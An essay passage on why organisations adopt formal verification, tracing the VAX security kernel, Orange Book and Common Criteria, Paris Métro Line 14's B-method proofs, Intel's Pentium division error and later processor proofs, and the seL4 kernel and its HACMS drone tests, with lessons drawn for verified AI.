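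Paul Karger, Mary Ellen Zurko and three colleagues described the work in *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (1991). VAX was Digital's main line of computers. The kernel ran well enough for the team to do much of its own programming on it, but security made it slower. Judith Hall and Paul Robinson, who worked on the hardware side, reported in 1991 that a simulated machine ran a mix of editing and transaction processing at roughly half the speed of an ordinary VAX.

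Even a perfect proof of the two rules would have left a way to leak information. A program at the Top Secret level can keep the processor busy or leave it idle, and a program at a lower level can time its own work and read the pattern as a message. Nobody knew how to block every such channel without crippling the computer. The Orange Book's guidance therefore treated a channel slower than one bit a second as acceptable in most settings, although a program could leak 10,800 characters a day at one bit a second. Digital's engineers slowed these channels by making the clocks that programs could read less precise.

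Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but customers did not start full trials until late 1989. The trials went well, and Karger and his colleagues thought the kernel could earn an A1 grade. But the formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, was still unfinished, and the people writing it had never worked as closely with the programmers as they wanted.

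By then the VAX model the team had designed the kernel for was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in a building, and customers in the trial complained. Many organisations were also replacing shared computers with individual workstations. The State Department restricted exports of systems graded B3 or A1 so tightly that Digital expected to lose even sales to close NATO allies.

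Lipner ran the group responsible and decided to cancel the project. Some of the engineers believed there were enough customers, but he concluded that Digital would lose less by stopping than by selling a product that would never pay for itself. He later reviewed the project's engineering lessons with Zurko and Trent Jaeger in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (2012), which covers access control, the kernel's layered structure and how to verify such a system.

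### Why the orders did not come

Other companies had a similar experience. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version, it asked its marketing staff how many more customers A1 would bring than B3. They estimated 5% at best, or one or two customers on sales of 30, and Honeywell stopped the formal work. IBM built a B2 version of a personal-computer operating system, then gave it to a security consultancy that Walker, the author of the government's strategy, had founded after leaving the Pentagon.

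The extra revenue from proof, *B* in the adoption rule, was tiny because the military didn't buy what it had said it needed. Agencies would put strict security requirements in their requests for bids, then weaken or waive them. This was understandable, because evaluation could take years, which left a highly graded product expensive and out of date by the time it went on sale, while a cheaper modern one was available at once. Each waiver shrank the market and made the next secure product more expensive.

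A market can fail even when every buyer works for the same government. Suppose a proved kernel costs $30m to develop, and each sale brings in $1m more than the cost of supplying it. If 50 agencies need the kernel, the developer expects to make $20m. If each agency has an even chance of getting a waiver, the developer expects 25 sales and a loss of $5m, so it doesn't build the kernel. An agency that takes a waiver gets a newer and cheaper computer, but the other 49 share the harm of having no secure one to buy.

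The officials who ran the scheme had expected commercial customers to make up the shortfall in buyers. But banks and manufacturers didn't sort their staff by security clearance. They worried less about information flowing from a higher level to a lower one than about somebody altering their records, which the proofs did not address. The model was awkward even for the military. According to Lipner, a Navy trial found an email system based on it almost unusable. Developers could make such systems workable by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions weakened the guarantee.

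Companies also found it hard to predict what a grade would require. A 1982 draft of the criteria named RACF, an IBM security product, as an example of C2. In 1984 the evaluators gave it only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the product too much, but a rival included it and got a C2. Evaluators later demanded design documents that the criteria for C2 and B1 barely mentioned, so companies wrote them for the evaluators, who were the only people to use them.

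The government did create demand at a lower level. A 1987 policy ("C2 by '92") required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Most large vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and government buyers soon had trouble buying one without that grade. The requirement worked because vendors could meet it with the product they already sold to everyone else. Lipner considers it an open question whether they would have added the same features anyway. He presents this history as a warning to people who want to mandate better security. His judgment deserves weight, though he is also explaining a decision of his own.

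The Pentagon did get some A1 systems. Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* lists SCOMP, Aesec's GEMSOS and Boeing's SNS Server as examples. Another was Blacker, a set of devices protecting the military's Defense Data Network. Work on Blacker began in 1984, and it received its A1 grade in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Its developers rewrote their specifications about three times on average before the proofs became manageable. Because the government had commissioned Blacker for its own network, the developer did not have to guess how many customers would want it.

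### The Common Criteria and the certification of contractors

At the end of the 1990s an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. It had seven levels of assurance, and the highest, EAL7, required a formally verified design. The Common Criteria described EAL4 as the highest level that a company could probably afford for a product it had already built, and mainstream products went no higher. Microsoft obtained EAL4 for Windows 2000 in 2002. The evaluation assumed well-behaved users and covered only casual or accidental attempts to break in, so it gave little assurance about computers connected to the internet.

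The seller chooses and pays the laboratory, an arrangement that Ross Anderson had already criticised for rewarding leniency. The buyer sees a certificate but seldom reads the many pages that define what the laboratory examined. Lipner writes that when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, evaluated products proved no more resistant to attack than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features. Member countries now generally recognise one another's certificates only up to EAL2, or where they have agreed common requirements for a type of product.

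Chips for bank cards and passports are an exception. Their makers often obtain EAL5 or EAL6 certification, and EAL6 requires a formal model of the security rules. Their customers, banks and governments, bear the losses from fraud and forgery themselves and buy chips by the million.

The Pentagon has since become stricter about its suppliers' own security, though it doesn't ask for proof. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements, but for years the Pentagon mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not meeting the requirements consistently. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme is meant to check compliance, and its requirements began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025. During the first year the Pentagon has mainly asked for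 self-assessments. Under the published schedule, many contracts will require a certificate from an outside assessor starting on 10 November 2026, and the programme will apply in full two years later. The contractor hires and pays the assessor, so CMMC could repeat one weakness of the Common Criteria. However, a company without the required certificate cannot win the contract, so it has a much stronger reason to comply than it would if purchasing officers could waive the requirement, as they could with the earlier grades.

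### Line 14 and the B method

RATP wanted a line on which computers would drive the trains, keep them apart and control the doors. Matra Transport, later part of Siemens, developed the safety software with the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial had devised. A programmer using B starts with an abstract description of the system and adds detail in stages until the description is close enough to ordinary code for a tool to translate it. At each stage the B software lists proof obligations, which are the statements that must be true for the new version to agree with the one before. The programmer must prove all of them.

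In a much simplified railway, *rear* is the position of the back of one train, in metres along the track, and *limit* is the furthest point that the following train may reach. The safety rule is

*limit* ≤ *rear*.

When the following train asks to go as far as *x*, the software sets *limit* to *x* or *rear*, whichever is smaller. The proof obligation is that the smaller of *x* and *rear* is at most *rear*, which is always true. When the train in front moves by *d* metres, the obligation is that if *limit* ≤ *rear*, then *limit* ≤ *rear* + *d*. This is true if *d* is zero or more. But a train can roll backwards. If *rear* and *limit* are both 900 and *d* is −5, *rear* becomes 895 and the rule fails. The programmer can't complete the proof and has to change the design, perhaps by keeping the limit some distance behind the train. A tester would have caught the problem only by thinking to test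 a train that rolls back.

Patrick Behm, Paul Benoit, Alain Faivre and Jean-Marc Meynadier reported the results in *Météor* (1999), named after the project. The team wrote 115,000 lines of B and translated them into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. The B software generated 27,800 proof obligations and proved nearly 92% of them automatically. People had to guide the proofs of the remaining 2,250 or so, which took about seven person-months.

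The B proofs went down almost to the code, unlike those for A1. Matra ran the translated program on a processor that used a coding technique to detect hardware faults and many translation errors. The team dropped the usual tests of individual program components. Behm and his co-authors, who worked for Matra and RATP and had an interest in the project's success, reported that nobody had found an error in the proved software after the proofs were finished, either in later testing or in the first months of operation. Staff at ClearSy, a company that sells B tools, wrote in 2007 that the line was still running version 1.0 and that nobody had yet found a bug. That is a strong record, though Matra's processor and system tests may have contributed to it.

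The proofs did not cover every danger to passengers. They assumed that the brakes would stop a train within a stated distance, that sensors reported positions correctly and that the description of the track was accurate. Other engineers had to check those assumptions. But the worst accident the software could cause was a collision, and preventing collisions corresponds closely to a rule about distances. That rule is much easier to state than a requirement that a shared computer never leak information.

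### How voluntary was it?

RATP had practical reasons to want proof. The trains had no drivers, so nobody on board could notice a software error and brake. RATP expected to run the system for decades, so it could spread the cost of the proof over many years. RATP itself would also have to answer for an accident.

RATP had also helped develop SACEM in the 1980s, a computerised signalling system for one of the busiest suburban lines in Paris, and the project's engineers proved parts of the program after writing it. RATP then joined the national railway and equipment makers in supporting the development of professional tools for B. It also had its own specialists who could examine a supplier's safety software, so it did not have to rely on a certificate.

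No law required RATP or Matra to use formal proof, but they needed the French state's approval to carry passengers and had to present a convincing safety case to get it. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, came into force as a full standard only in 2001, although drafts were circulating while Matra worked on Line 14. It "highly recommends" formal methods for the most safety-critical software, so a supplier who doesn't use them should justify the alternative. Many suppliers have met the standard with extensive testing and review.

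Line 14 is therefore poor evidence that companies adopt proof unprompted, because Matra had to satisfy both a state that required strong evidence of safety and a customer determined to have proof. It does show that a company may choose proof under a legal requirement that doesn't specify it. An operator that must convince a safety authority would have to pay for extensive testing anyway, so the extra cost of proof, *C*, is smaller than for a company that could otherwise sell its product untested.

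### What made RATP's demand credible

Digital invested its own money in the hope that many agencies would later buy its product, and any of them could change its mind. Matra did not face that risk because RATP signed a contract for one system and paid for the work. The Pentagon could have offered a comparable commitment by ordering a fixed number of kernels in advance or by refusing waivers, but either would have made its agencies wait for slower computers that lacked features they wanted.

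In Paris, the organisation that asked for proof would also operate the trains, and a collision on Line 14 would have been on the evening news. In the US government, the National Security Agency ran the centre that graded products, but officials elsewhere chose which computers to buy. Those officials were answerable for budgets and delivery dates, and a leak of secrets through a flaw in the operating system might never have been discovered.

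Development time also mattered. Eight years did little harm to a metro that would use the same trains and tunnels for decades, but in that time Digital's customers began replacing the kind of computer it had proved secure. A buyer of AI today is closer to the Pentagon's position, since models become outdated within months.

One expert buyer could bring a proof method into lasting use. Siemens kept using B after Line 14, including for an automatic shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport whose safety software had 158,000 lines of Ada. People had to guide only 3.3% of its 43,610 proofs, down from 8.1% on Line 14, because each project added to the rules that the tools could apply automatically. RATP had helped pay for the expensive early learning, and later customers benefited.

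## Intel after the Pentium division error: proof adopted by the firm that paid for the mistake

When Intel began verifying its processors in the mid-1990s, it had recently taken a $475m charge because of a division error in the Pentium, its newest processor for personal computers. No customer like RATP was asking it for proofs, and it had no safety authority to satisfy.

### Five wrong entries in a table

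A processor divides one digit at a time, much as a schoolchild does long division. Intel's previous chips found one binary digit at each step. The Pentium worked in base 4 and found the equivalent of two, so it divided twice as fast. It chose each digit by looking up the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder in a table of 2,048 entries built into the chip.

The chosen digit only has to be close, because this method allows negative digits. In decimal, someone dividing 58 by 2 could start with a 3 in the tens place, which is too big and leaves 58 − 60 = −2. A next digit of −1 corrects the mistake, since 30 − 1 = 29. The Pentium's digits ran from −2 to 2, so all the digits after a given one could add at most

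2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

of a unit in that digit's place. The chip could never make up a larger shortfall. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0.

The chip needed the missing table entries so seldom that only about one random division in 9 billion went wrong, usually in the ninth or tenth digit. Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, used other people's lists of wrong answers to work out how the Pentium must divide, and predicted a much larger error for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. He didn't own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop to try it, according to the 1995 article reprinted in MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*.

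| | Quotient |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449… |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739068… |

Multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

Intel blamed a script that dropped five entries from the division table while copying it into the chip's design. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the circuit under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The missing entries fit a mathematical mistake about where the table's boundary should lie, so he doubts Intel's explanation. A proof about the division method would have exposed a wrong boundary but missed entries lost in copying. Catching both errors requires a proof about the detailed design used to make the chip.

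### How a rare error became expensive

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, noticed in October 1994 that a Pentium and an older computer gave different results for a long sum. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) recounts ruling out his program, the compiler and the circuit board before calling Intel on 24 October. Six days later he still had no explanation, so he emailed a dozen journalists and programmers. Intel's testers had found the error months earlier, and the company had corrected the design without telling existing owners. It now offered replacements only to customers who convinced it they needed the accuracy.

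The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Stops Shipping Pentium PCs* (1994) reported that Intel said a typical spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM said it could be as often as every 24 days. Much of the gap came from how many divisions each company assumed. Intel assumed 1,000 a day, while IBM's spokesman, quoted in The Independent's *What's bugging Intel?*, assumed a spreadsheet doing 5,000 a second for 15 minutes, or 4.5 million a day. At one error per 9 billion random divisions, IBM's figure gives an error every 2,000 days. To get to 24 days, IBM must also have assumed that the numbers in real spreadsheets trigger the error about 80 times as often as random ones. IBM had an interest in the answer because it made a competing processor. Tests by the magazine PC Week, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Both IBM, Intel Off on Error Rate* (1994), found an error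 as often as every 44 days for people who frequently divided large numbers.

IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. Eight days later Intel apologised and offered a new chip to anyone who asked. Intel's *1994 Annual Report* put the cost of replacing and writing off the processors at $475m before tax. Fourth-quarter profit fell to $372m, from $594m a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Takes $475-Million Earnings Hit* (1995).

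The error cost Intel's customers money too. The consultancy Gartner estimated that a company would spend between $31 and $289 per computer to find and replace the faulty chips, even if Intel supplied new ones free (Los Angeles Times, *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip*). But Intel bore most of the visible cost, whereas CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the cost of its outage.

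Intel may have paid more than the loss the error would have caused. Thomas Nicely largely agreed with Intel about the average user, and wrote that a wrong result on a Pentium was at least 1,000 times more likely to come from software than from the division error. Shirriff thinks society spent a huge amount on replacements for very little gain. The company's share of the loss, *s* in the adoption rule, is normally below 1, but for the Pentium it was probably above 1, because Intel had to replace chips that would never have given their owners a wrong answer that mattered.

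Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, suggested that the error caused an outcry because it was unusually easy to demonstrate. Anyone could type Coe's numbers into a calculator program and get the same wrong answer every time. Some of Intel's earlier 386 processors had multiplied wrongly, but only at particular temperatures, voltages and speeds. Intel labelled those chips as suitable only for 16-bit software and kept selling them, and people soon forgot about the fault.

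### From research project to replacement for testing

In *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (2019), McLellan, writing for Cadence, which sells formal verification tools, describes the reaction of Intel's management to the error as "don't ever let this happen again". By his account, Intel began in 1996 to prove properties of its floating-point circuits, which handle numbers with fractions.

Testing could not have given the same assurance, because each of the two inputs to such a circuit can have 80 bits, which makes 2^160 possible pairs, or about 10^48. Harrison (2003), in *Formal Verification at Intel*, estimates that the designers of the Pentium 4 introduced about 8,000 bugs. Testing and proof together caught nearly all of them before Intel manufactured a chip, but the number introduced had been quadrupling with each generation.

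Intel's main technique was symbolic simulation, which runs a model of a circuit on letters instead of numbers. To check a circuit that adds two bits, *a* and *b*, a tester would try all four combinations of 0 and 1. Symbolic simulation runs the circuit once and produces two formulas: the carry is 1 when *a* and *b* are both 1, and the sum bit is 1 when exactly one of them is. A program then checks that these formulas match the specification. One run covers every input, although for multiplication and division the formulas become so large that engineers have to split the problem into parts.

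Harrison worked on problems that this method handles badly. The international standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754, defines a correct quotient in terms of real numbers. In the usual setting, the processor must return the representable number nearest to the exact quotient. Proving that a whole division method does this requires theorems about real numbers and rounding, so Harrison used a proof checker called HOL Light. Some of his proofs ran to 100 million steps.

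The proofs covered division, square roots and functions such as sine for Intel's Itanium processors, which carried out division in software. Harrison reports in *Floating-point verification* that the proofs uncovered bugs and also made some of the software faster. While formalising a published theorem about division, he and his colleagues noticed that one of its assumptions was stronger than necessary, and they used a weaker one to design more efficient methods. Intel could therefore set some of the gains against the cost of the proofs.

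The largest project was for the Core i7, which Intel launched in 2008. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, describe how Intel used proof as the main check on the part of the chip that does its calculations. That part carries out more than 2,700 kinds of microinstruction, the small operations into which a processor breaks each instruction in a program. For each one, the team proved a statement of the form

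*conditions* ⇒ *result* = *spec*(*operation*, *inputs*).

The conditions were assumptions about how the rest of the chip would behave. The team turned them into automatic checks that ran during tests of the whole processor, and had to correct many of the assumptions as a result.

The work took about 20 person-years. More than 500 engineers typically work on a new processor for two to three years, so the proofs needed at most about 2% of the labour. The team was only slightly larger than one doing ordinary testing would have been. It kept some early tests but dropped the most laborious kind, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and generate random inputs until every situation has been covered. Kaivola and his colleagues could do this because they inherited methods and reusable code from about a decade of earlier projects.

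Three bugs in the team's part of the chip survived into the first manufactured samples, fewer than in any other major part, and Intel fixed them before selling the processor. This is a good result, but the comparison is not controlled, since the other parts may be harder to get right. Two more bugs got past the proofs and were caught by tests of the whole chip. Of the five, two were in logic the team had not finished verifying, and three escaped because the specification was wrong. In one of those three, the engineers had copied both the circuit and its specification from an earlier processor and missed the same intended change in each, so the two matched and the proof succeeded.

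### Why it paid

Kaivola and colleagues explain why Intel had not used proof this heavily before. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs, so a proof done afterwards finds only a few more, at considerable expense. A partial proof does not save much testing either, because testers still have to exercise the whole design. Projects had therefore reserved proof for places where a missed bug would be "so visible and costly" that it justified the extra work. Following this rule, Intel's decision-makers left most of each processor to testing.

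Arithmetic was unusually well suited to voluntary adoption of proof. Anyone can check a quotient, and in 1994 Intel bore the cost of replacing chips that gave wrong ones. Each error avoided saved Intel money, whether or not buyers understood its proofs. Proof could therefore be worthwhile even if it brought in no extra revenue (*B* = 0). Most of the specification was also already available in a published standard that other manufacturers used.

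The cost of repairing chips after sale, which Omohundro gives as the reason chip makers use proof more, also mattered, but repair was possible even in 1994. Coe, Cleve Moler of MathWorks and several others wrote software that recognised divisors that could trigger the error and multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which gave the right answer. But every program that divided would have needed the change. From 1995 Intel's processors could load small corrections to some of their internal instructions, which made certain errors cheaper to fix, yet Intel still increased its use of proof. Amazon also uses proof for cloud software that it can update at any time, so costly repairs cannot be the only motive.

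Other processor makers adopted proof without paying for a recall of their own. Harrison cites work at IBM and at Intel's rival AMD, where J Moore helped to verify a division program. Intel engineers wrote in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) that comprehensive proof of the part of the chip that does calculations had been standard in virtually all Core processor projects for two decades. It is harder to say how far the practice has spread among smaller chip companies, because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell formal tools, such as Siemens, which sponsors the industry's best-known survey of verification practice.

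### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers announced two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that let a program steal data without any instruction giving a wrong answer. Modern processors start on later instructions before finishing earlier ones, and throw away the results if the later ones should not have run.

Meltdown used this habit to read memory reserved for the operating system. Suppose the secret there is the number 83. The attacker's program tries to read it. The processor will block the read, but it first carries on briefly with the next instruction, which uses the secret to choose one of 256 places in the program's own memory and load it. The processor then cancels both instructions, but the contents of place 83 remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can reach quickly. The program times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places, and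 the fastest, number 83, reveals the secret. Spectre instead causes another program to work ahead on its own secrets. It affected processors from most major makers, whereas Meltdown mainly affected Intel's.

The Core i7 was among the vulnerable processors, and the proofs of its arithmetic did not cover this flaw. Kaivola's team proved a statement about the result of each microinstruction, which did not address how long later instructions take or what remains in the cache. Their model of the chip omitted memory and caches, a sensible simplification for checking arithmetic. The Pentagon's evaluators had worried in the 1980s about programs passing secrets through timing, but they were protecting military secrets, whereas Intel wanted to prevent wrong answers.

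Intel didn't recall the chips. Intel and software companies issued updates that slowed computers, and customers installed them. The slowdown was small for most everyday work but considerable for some programs that constantly call on the operating system. Intel had to pay for engineers and for changes to later processors, but its revenue rose 13% in 2018, to a record $70.8bn. In 2022 a federal judge in Oregon dismissed the customers' combined lawsuit. Few customers could have avoided the problem by switching, because rival processors were also vulnerable to Spectre. A customer whose data had leaked would probably never have found out.

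At Intel, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) responded by adapting the company's existing proof tools to search for data leaks, and found previously unknown potential leaks in the calculating part of the processor. No law required that work, so a company can extend its proofs to a harm that cost it far less than a recall. But McLellan notes that the weakness had been in plain view for 20 years, and Intel's proof engineers worked on it only after outsiders had demonstrated an attack.

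Many of the harms that advocates of verified AI fear would give customers even less reason to complain than Meltdown did. If an AI system helps its user attack a stranger, the user got what he asked for and has no reason to return the product. Judging by Intel, a developer would first prove the properties that its own customers can check, such as that an assistant never spends more than its owner allows. It might prove the others after somebody had shown publicly how they fail, but that would be too late if the first public failure were itself the disaster.

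## The seL4 kernel: a verified system that everyone may use and few will fund

Intel paid for its proofs and kept the savings, whereas the Australian researchers who verified seL4, a small operating system kernel, have let anyone use it for free since July 2014. They proved that the code itself was correct, which the makers of the A1 systems never had to do. Public bodies paid for most of that work, and it is hard to tell whether companies held back from funding it because they expected others to pay or because they did not want the product enough.

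### What the proofs establish

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the jobs that need full control of the processor, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use something only if it holds a capability, a kind of token that names an object and lists what the holder may do with it.

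*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof in layers. The top layer is an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does. The layers below it are a more detailed design, the C code, and the binary code that the processor runs. The team proved that each layer refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher layer does not allow.

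In a simplified example, the specification for the part of a kernel that chooses which program runs next might say "choose any program that is ready", while the C code takes the first one in a queue. If programs 3 and 5 are ready and the code picks 3, that choice meets the specification. If some sequence of events could make the code pick program 7, which is not ready, the proof fails.

To rule out such sequences, the team had to find invariants, which are statements that are true before and after every operation. One invariant is that each reference in memory points to an object of the right kind. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first refinement step. The second step, down to the C code, exposed 144 defects, in addition to 16 found earlier through students' projects and work on another version. In one place the code took 0 to mean that no device was waiting for attention, but the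 hardware used 255.

Three further results concern security. A program cannot change data unless its capabilities allow it, it cannot acquire more authority than the system's policy gives it, and in a suitably configured system it cannot learn another program's secrets. The third was the hardest to prove, because refinement does not preserve secrecy. Suppose the specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready, and the code picks program 3 when a secret bit is 0 and program 5 when it is 1. The code meets the specification, but anyone who sees which program runs learns the bit. The team had to remove such choices from the specification and then repair the earlier proofs, which took more than 18 person-months.

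The theorems still rest on assumptions. Klein and colleagues did not prove the code that starts the kernel, the short passages of handwritten assembly, or cache management, and they assumed that the hardware works as described. The secrecy proof does not cover leaks through timing, so an attack like Meltdown could succeed without contradicting any of the theorems. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, reports that seL4 ran on seven types of processor by 2018, but that the whole chain of proofs was current for only one.

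### What it cost

Donaldson (2026), a software-testing researcher at Imperial College London who used to work on formal methods, compares the kernel's 8,700 lines of C with about 165,000 lines of refinement proof. Supporting libraries and generated proofs bring the total to 200,000. By 2014, security proofs and later additions had brought it to 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications.

Klein and colleagues compare the cost of the kernel and its first correctness proof with two alternatives. The table's first row uses their estimate of the labour needed for an ordinary kernel of the same size, at the same cost per person-year.

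| | Person-years | Cost per line of code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel, no special assurance (estimate) | 4 | $64 |
| seL4, including research and new tools | 22.7 | $362 |
| A second kernel by the same methods (estimate) | 8 | $127 |
| Rule of thumb for EAL6 certification | | $1,000 |

By the rule of thumb for EAL6 certification, seL4 would have cost $8.7m, compared with about $3m for the kernel and its proof, even though the certificate gives less assurance than the proof. The $8.7m uses a corrected rate. An earlier paper by the team had put it at $10,000 a line, which Klein and colleagues call an embarrassing typo.

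That comparison matters only to a buyer who would otherwise pay for EAL6. Most buyers would compare seL4 with the ordinary kernel, which doesn't have the large extra cost of a proof. Even the second kernel, which has not been built, is estimated to take twice the labour of the ordinary one.

The proof did not make seL4 slow. Passing a message took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for OKL4, a related commercial kernel that was not verified. But the team could guarantee only that seL4 would respond to an interrupt, a device's request for attention, within 481 microseconds. Makers of commercial kernels for time-critical equipment typically claim a few microseconds. Klein and colleagues doubt that testing justifies those claims, but a buyer who needs a fast response might still choose one of those kernels.

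### When the program changes

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". It argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it, and that nobody would do this with thousands of lines of tedious logic about a program.

Their other argument was that real programs need constant modification. They wrote that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program that would stay the same, but they saw no reason to expect a modified version to be any easier to verify than the original.

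The paper was influential and made people angry. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, recounts that when the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis chose it for an anthology, a colleague objected to its polemical tone. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in 1979 with a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on the letter, he credits the paper with excellent observations but says it left readers to choose between ignoring verification and believing verification's most naive advocates, of whom he admits there were quite a few.

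Proof checkers answer much of the first argument, because nobody has to read the 480,000 lines, although people still have to read the specification.

The seL4 team's records allow a test of the second argument, because the team kept changing the kernel after it had begun the proofs.

| Change | Time to write | Time to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
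| New call combining existing ones | 1 day | about a week |
| Interrupts, memory tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permission to reply to a message | not given | about 1 person-year |

The last change affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. After it, the kernel created and deleted capabilities on the fly in places where earlier invariants had assumed it never would. Donaldson quotes De Millo and colleagues beside this example and credits them with anticipating the problem.

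They were partly right. If verifying a modified program were as hard as starting again, the reply feature would have taken 100% of the original effort, and the small optimisations would have been impractical. But a programmer cannot tell from the size of a change how much proof work it will need. A company that made one change like the reply feature each month would need about a dozen people to keep the proof up to date for a program that took 2.2 person-years to write.

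The team recovers some of that expense because it no longer has to fix implementation errors in the verified code. That saving is worth most in a program that changes little. In the adoption rule, *C* therefore includes a yearly cost that depends on how often the owner wants new features.

### Attacks on a drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, wanted to know whether proved software would withstand skilled attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) gave a red team of professional hackers the source code and design documents of several vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, describes the tests. The attackers had six weeks for each test and could attack remotely but could not touch the vehicle. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

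In the first round, before any improvements, the red team connected to a small commercial quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The team also compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, so thoroughly that it could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the software would discard any message that lacked the right credentials or format. After the researchers had worked for 16 months, the red team spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed. This version did not yet use seL4.

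In the second phase the researchers added a computer for communications and navigation, and used seL4 to divide it into one compartment for the security-critical code and another for Linux and unverified camera software. They included unverified software because real aircraft will always contain some. This time the red team started inside the Linux compartment with full administrator rights. It destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but could not escape from the compartment or disturb the flight.

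Boeing's engineers made similar changes to the helicopter, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. In February 2017 the helicopter flew over the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a pilot on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its main mission computer. The attack disabled some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

HACMS is impressive evidence because the attackers had more knowledge and access than most real attackers would, but it does not isolate the contribution of the proof. The researchers also changed the programming language, the authentication and the division into compartments, and the original quadcopter had almost no security. An unverified kernel with the same compartments might also have withstood six weeks of attack. A proved kernel is preferable because it should also withstand longer attacks or a better team, but a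 six-week test cannot show that.

### Who paid

Verification of seL4 began at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government. DARPA then paid for much of the work of applying it. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* put the aircraft project at $18m over four and a half years, shared among NICTA, Boeing, Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois and the University of Minnesota. That is about six times the cost of the kernel and its first proof. Much of the money went on new languages and tools, but the figure suggests that a free kernel can still be expensive to adopt.

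Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs, and that suppliers would then use their new skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps. The officials behind the Orange Book had hoped for something similar.

NICTA later became part of CSIRO, the national science agency. In 2021 CSIRO decided to disband the team because it regarded the technology as mature and wanted to concentrate on other work, particularly artificial intelligence. Part of the group continued at the University of New South Wales, and Andronick and Klein helped found Proofcraft, a company that extends and maintains the proofs for paying customers. The seL4 Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, had started a year earlier. Its member companies and universities pay fees towards maintaining the kernel. Governments have remained important customers for new proofs, and a more recent DARPA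 programme, PROVERS, supports further work with seL4.

Companies use the kernel. The 2018 article mentions uses in aerospace, autonomous aviation and connected devices. In 2022 Google researchers released KataOS, an experimental system for small machine-learning devices, built on seL4. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in the operating system for its electric cars, probably the largest commercial use so far. We can't tell how much of the proof applies to each product without knowing its exact seL4 version and processor. In 2026 Donaldson still counted seL4 among a few "islands of success" in a field that has had very limited practical impact.

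### A public good, or a product few wanted?

A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists, so few will pay to create it. Suppose that extending seL4's proofs to a new type of processor would cost $3m, and 20 companies would each gain $400,000 from it, or $8m in total. No company will spend $3m to gain $400,000. If each paid $150,000, all would be better off. But each company would gain more if the others funded the work without it, so they may never raise the money. If each company would gain only $100,000, the total gain would be $2m, which is less than the cost, and the companies would be right not to pay.

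CSIRO's withdrawal looks like a case of underfunding. The agency paid the team's salaries while carmakers and defence companies got much of the benefit. The shared specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues want for AI would have the same problem.

But if a shortage of funders were the only problem, seL4 would have many users who don't pay. Any company has been able to download it free since 2014, yet most makers of connected devices have chosen something else. Andronick (2018), a member of the seL4 team, said in the talk *seL4 & family* that verified software also had to be fast and cheap to get deployed, and listed the need for more features among the remaining challenges. Fisher and colleagues also cite the delay to a product's launch and the shortage of specialists, whom a 2006 estimate put at fewer than 5,000 worldwide.

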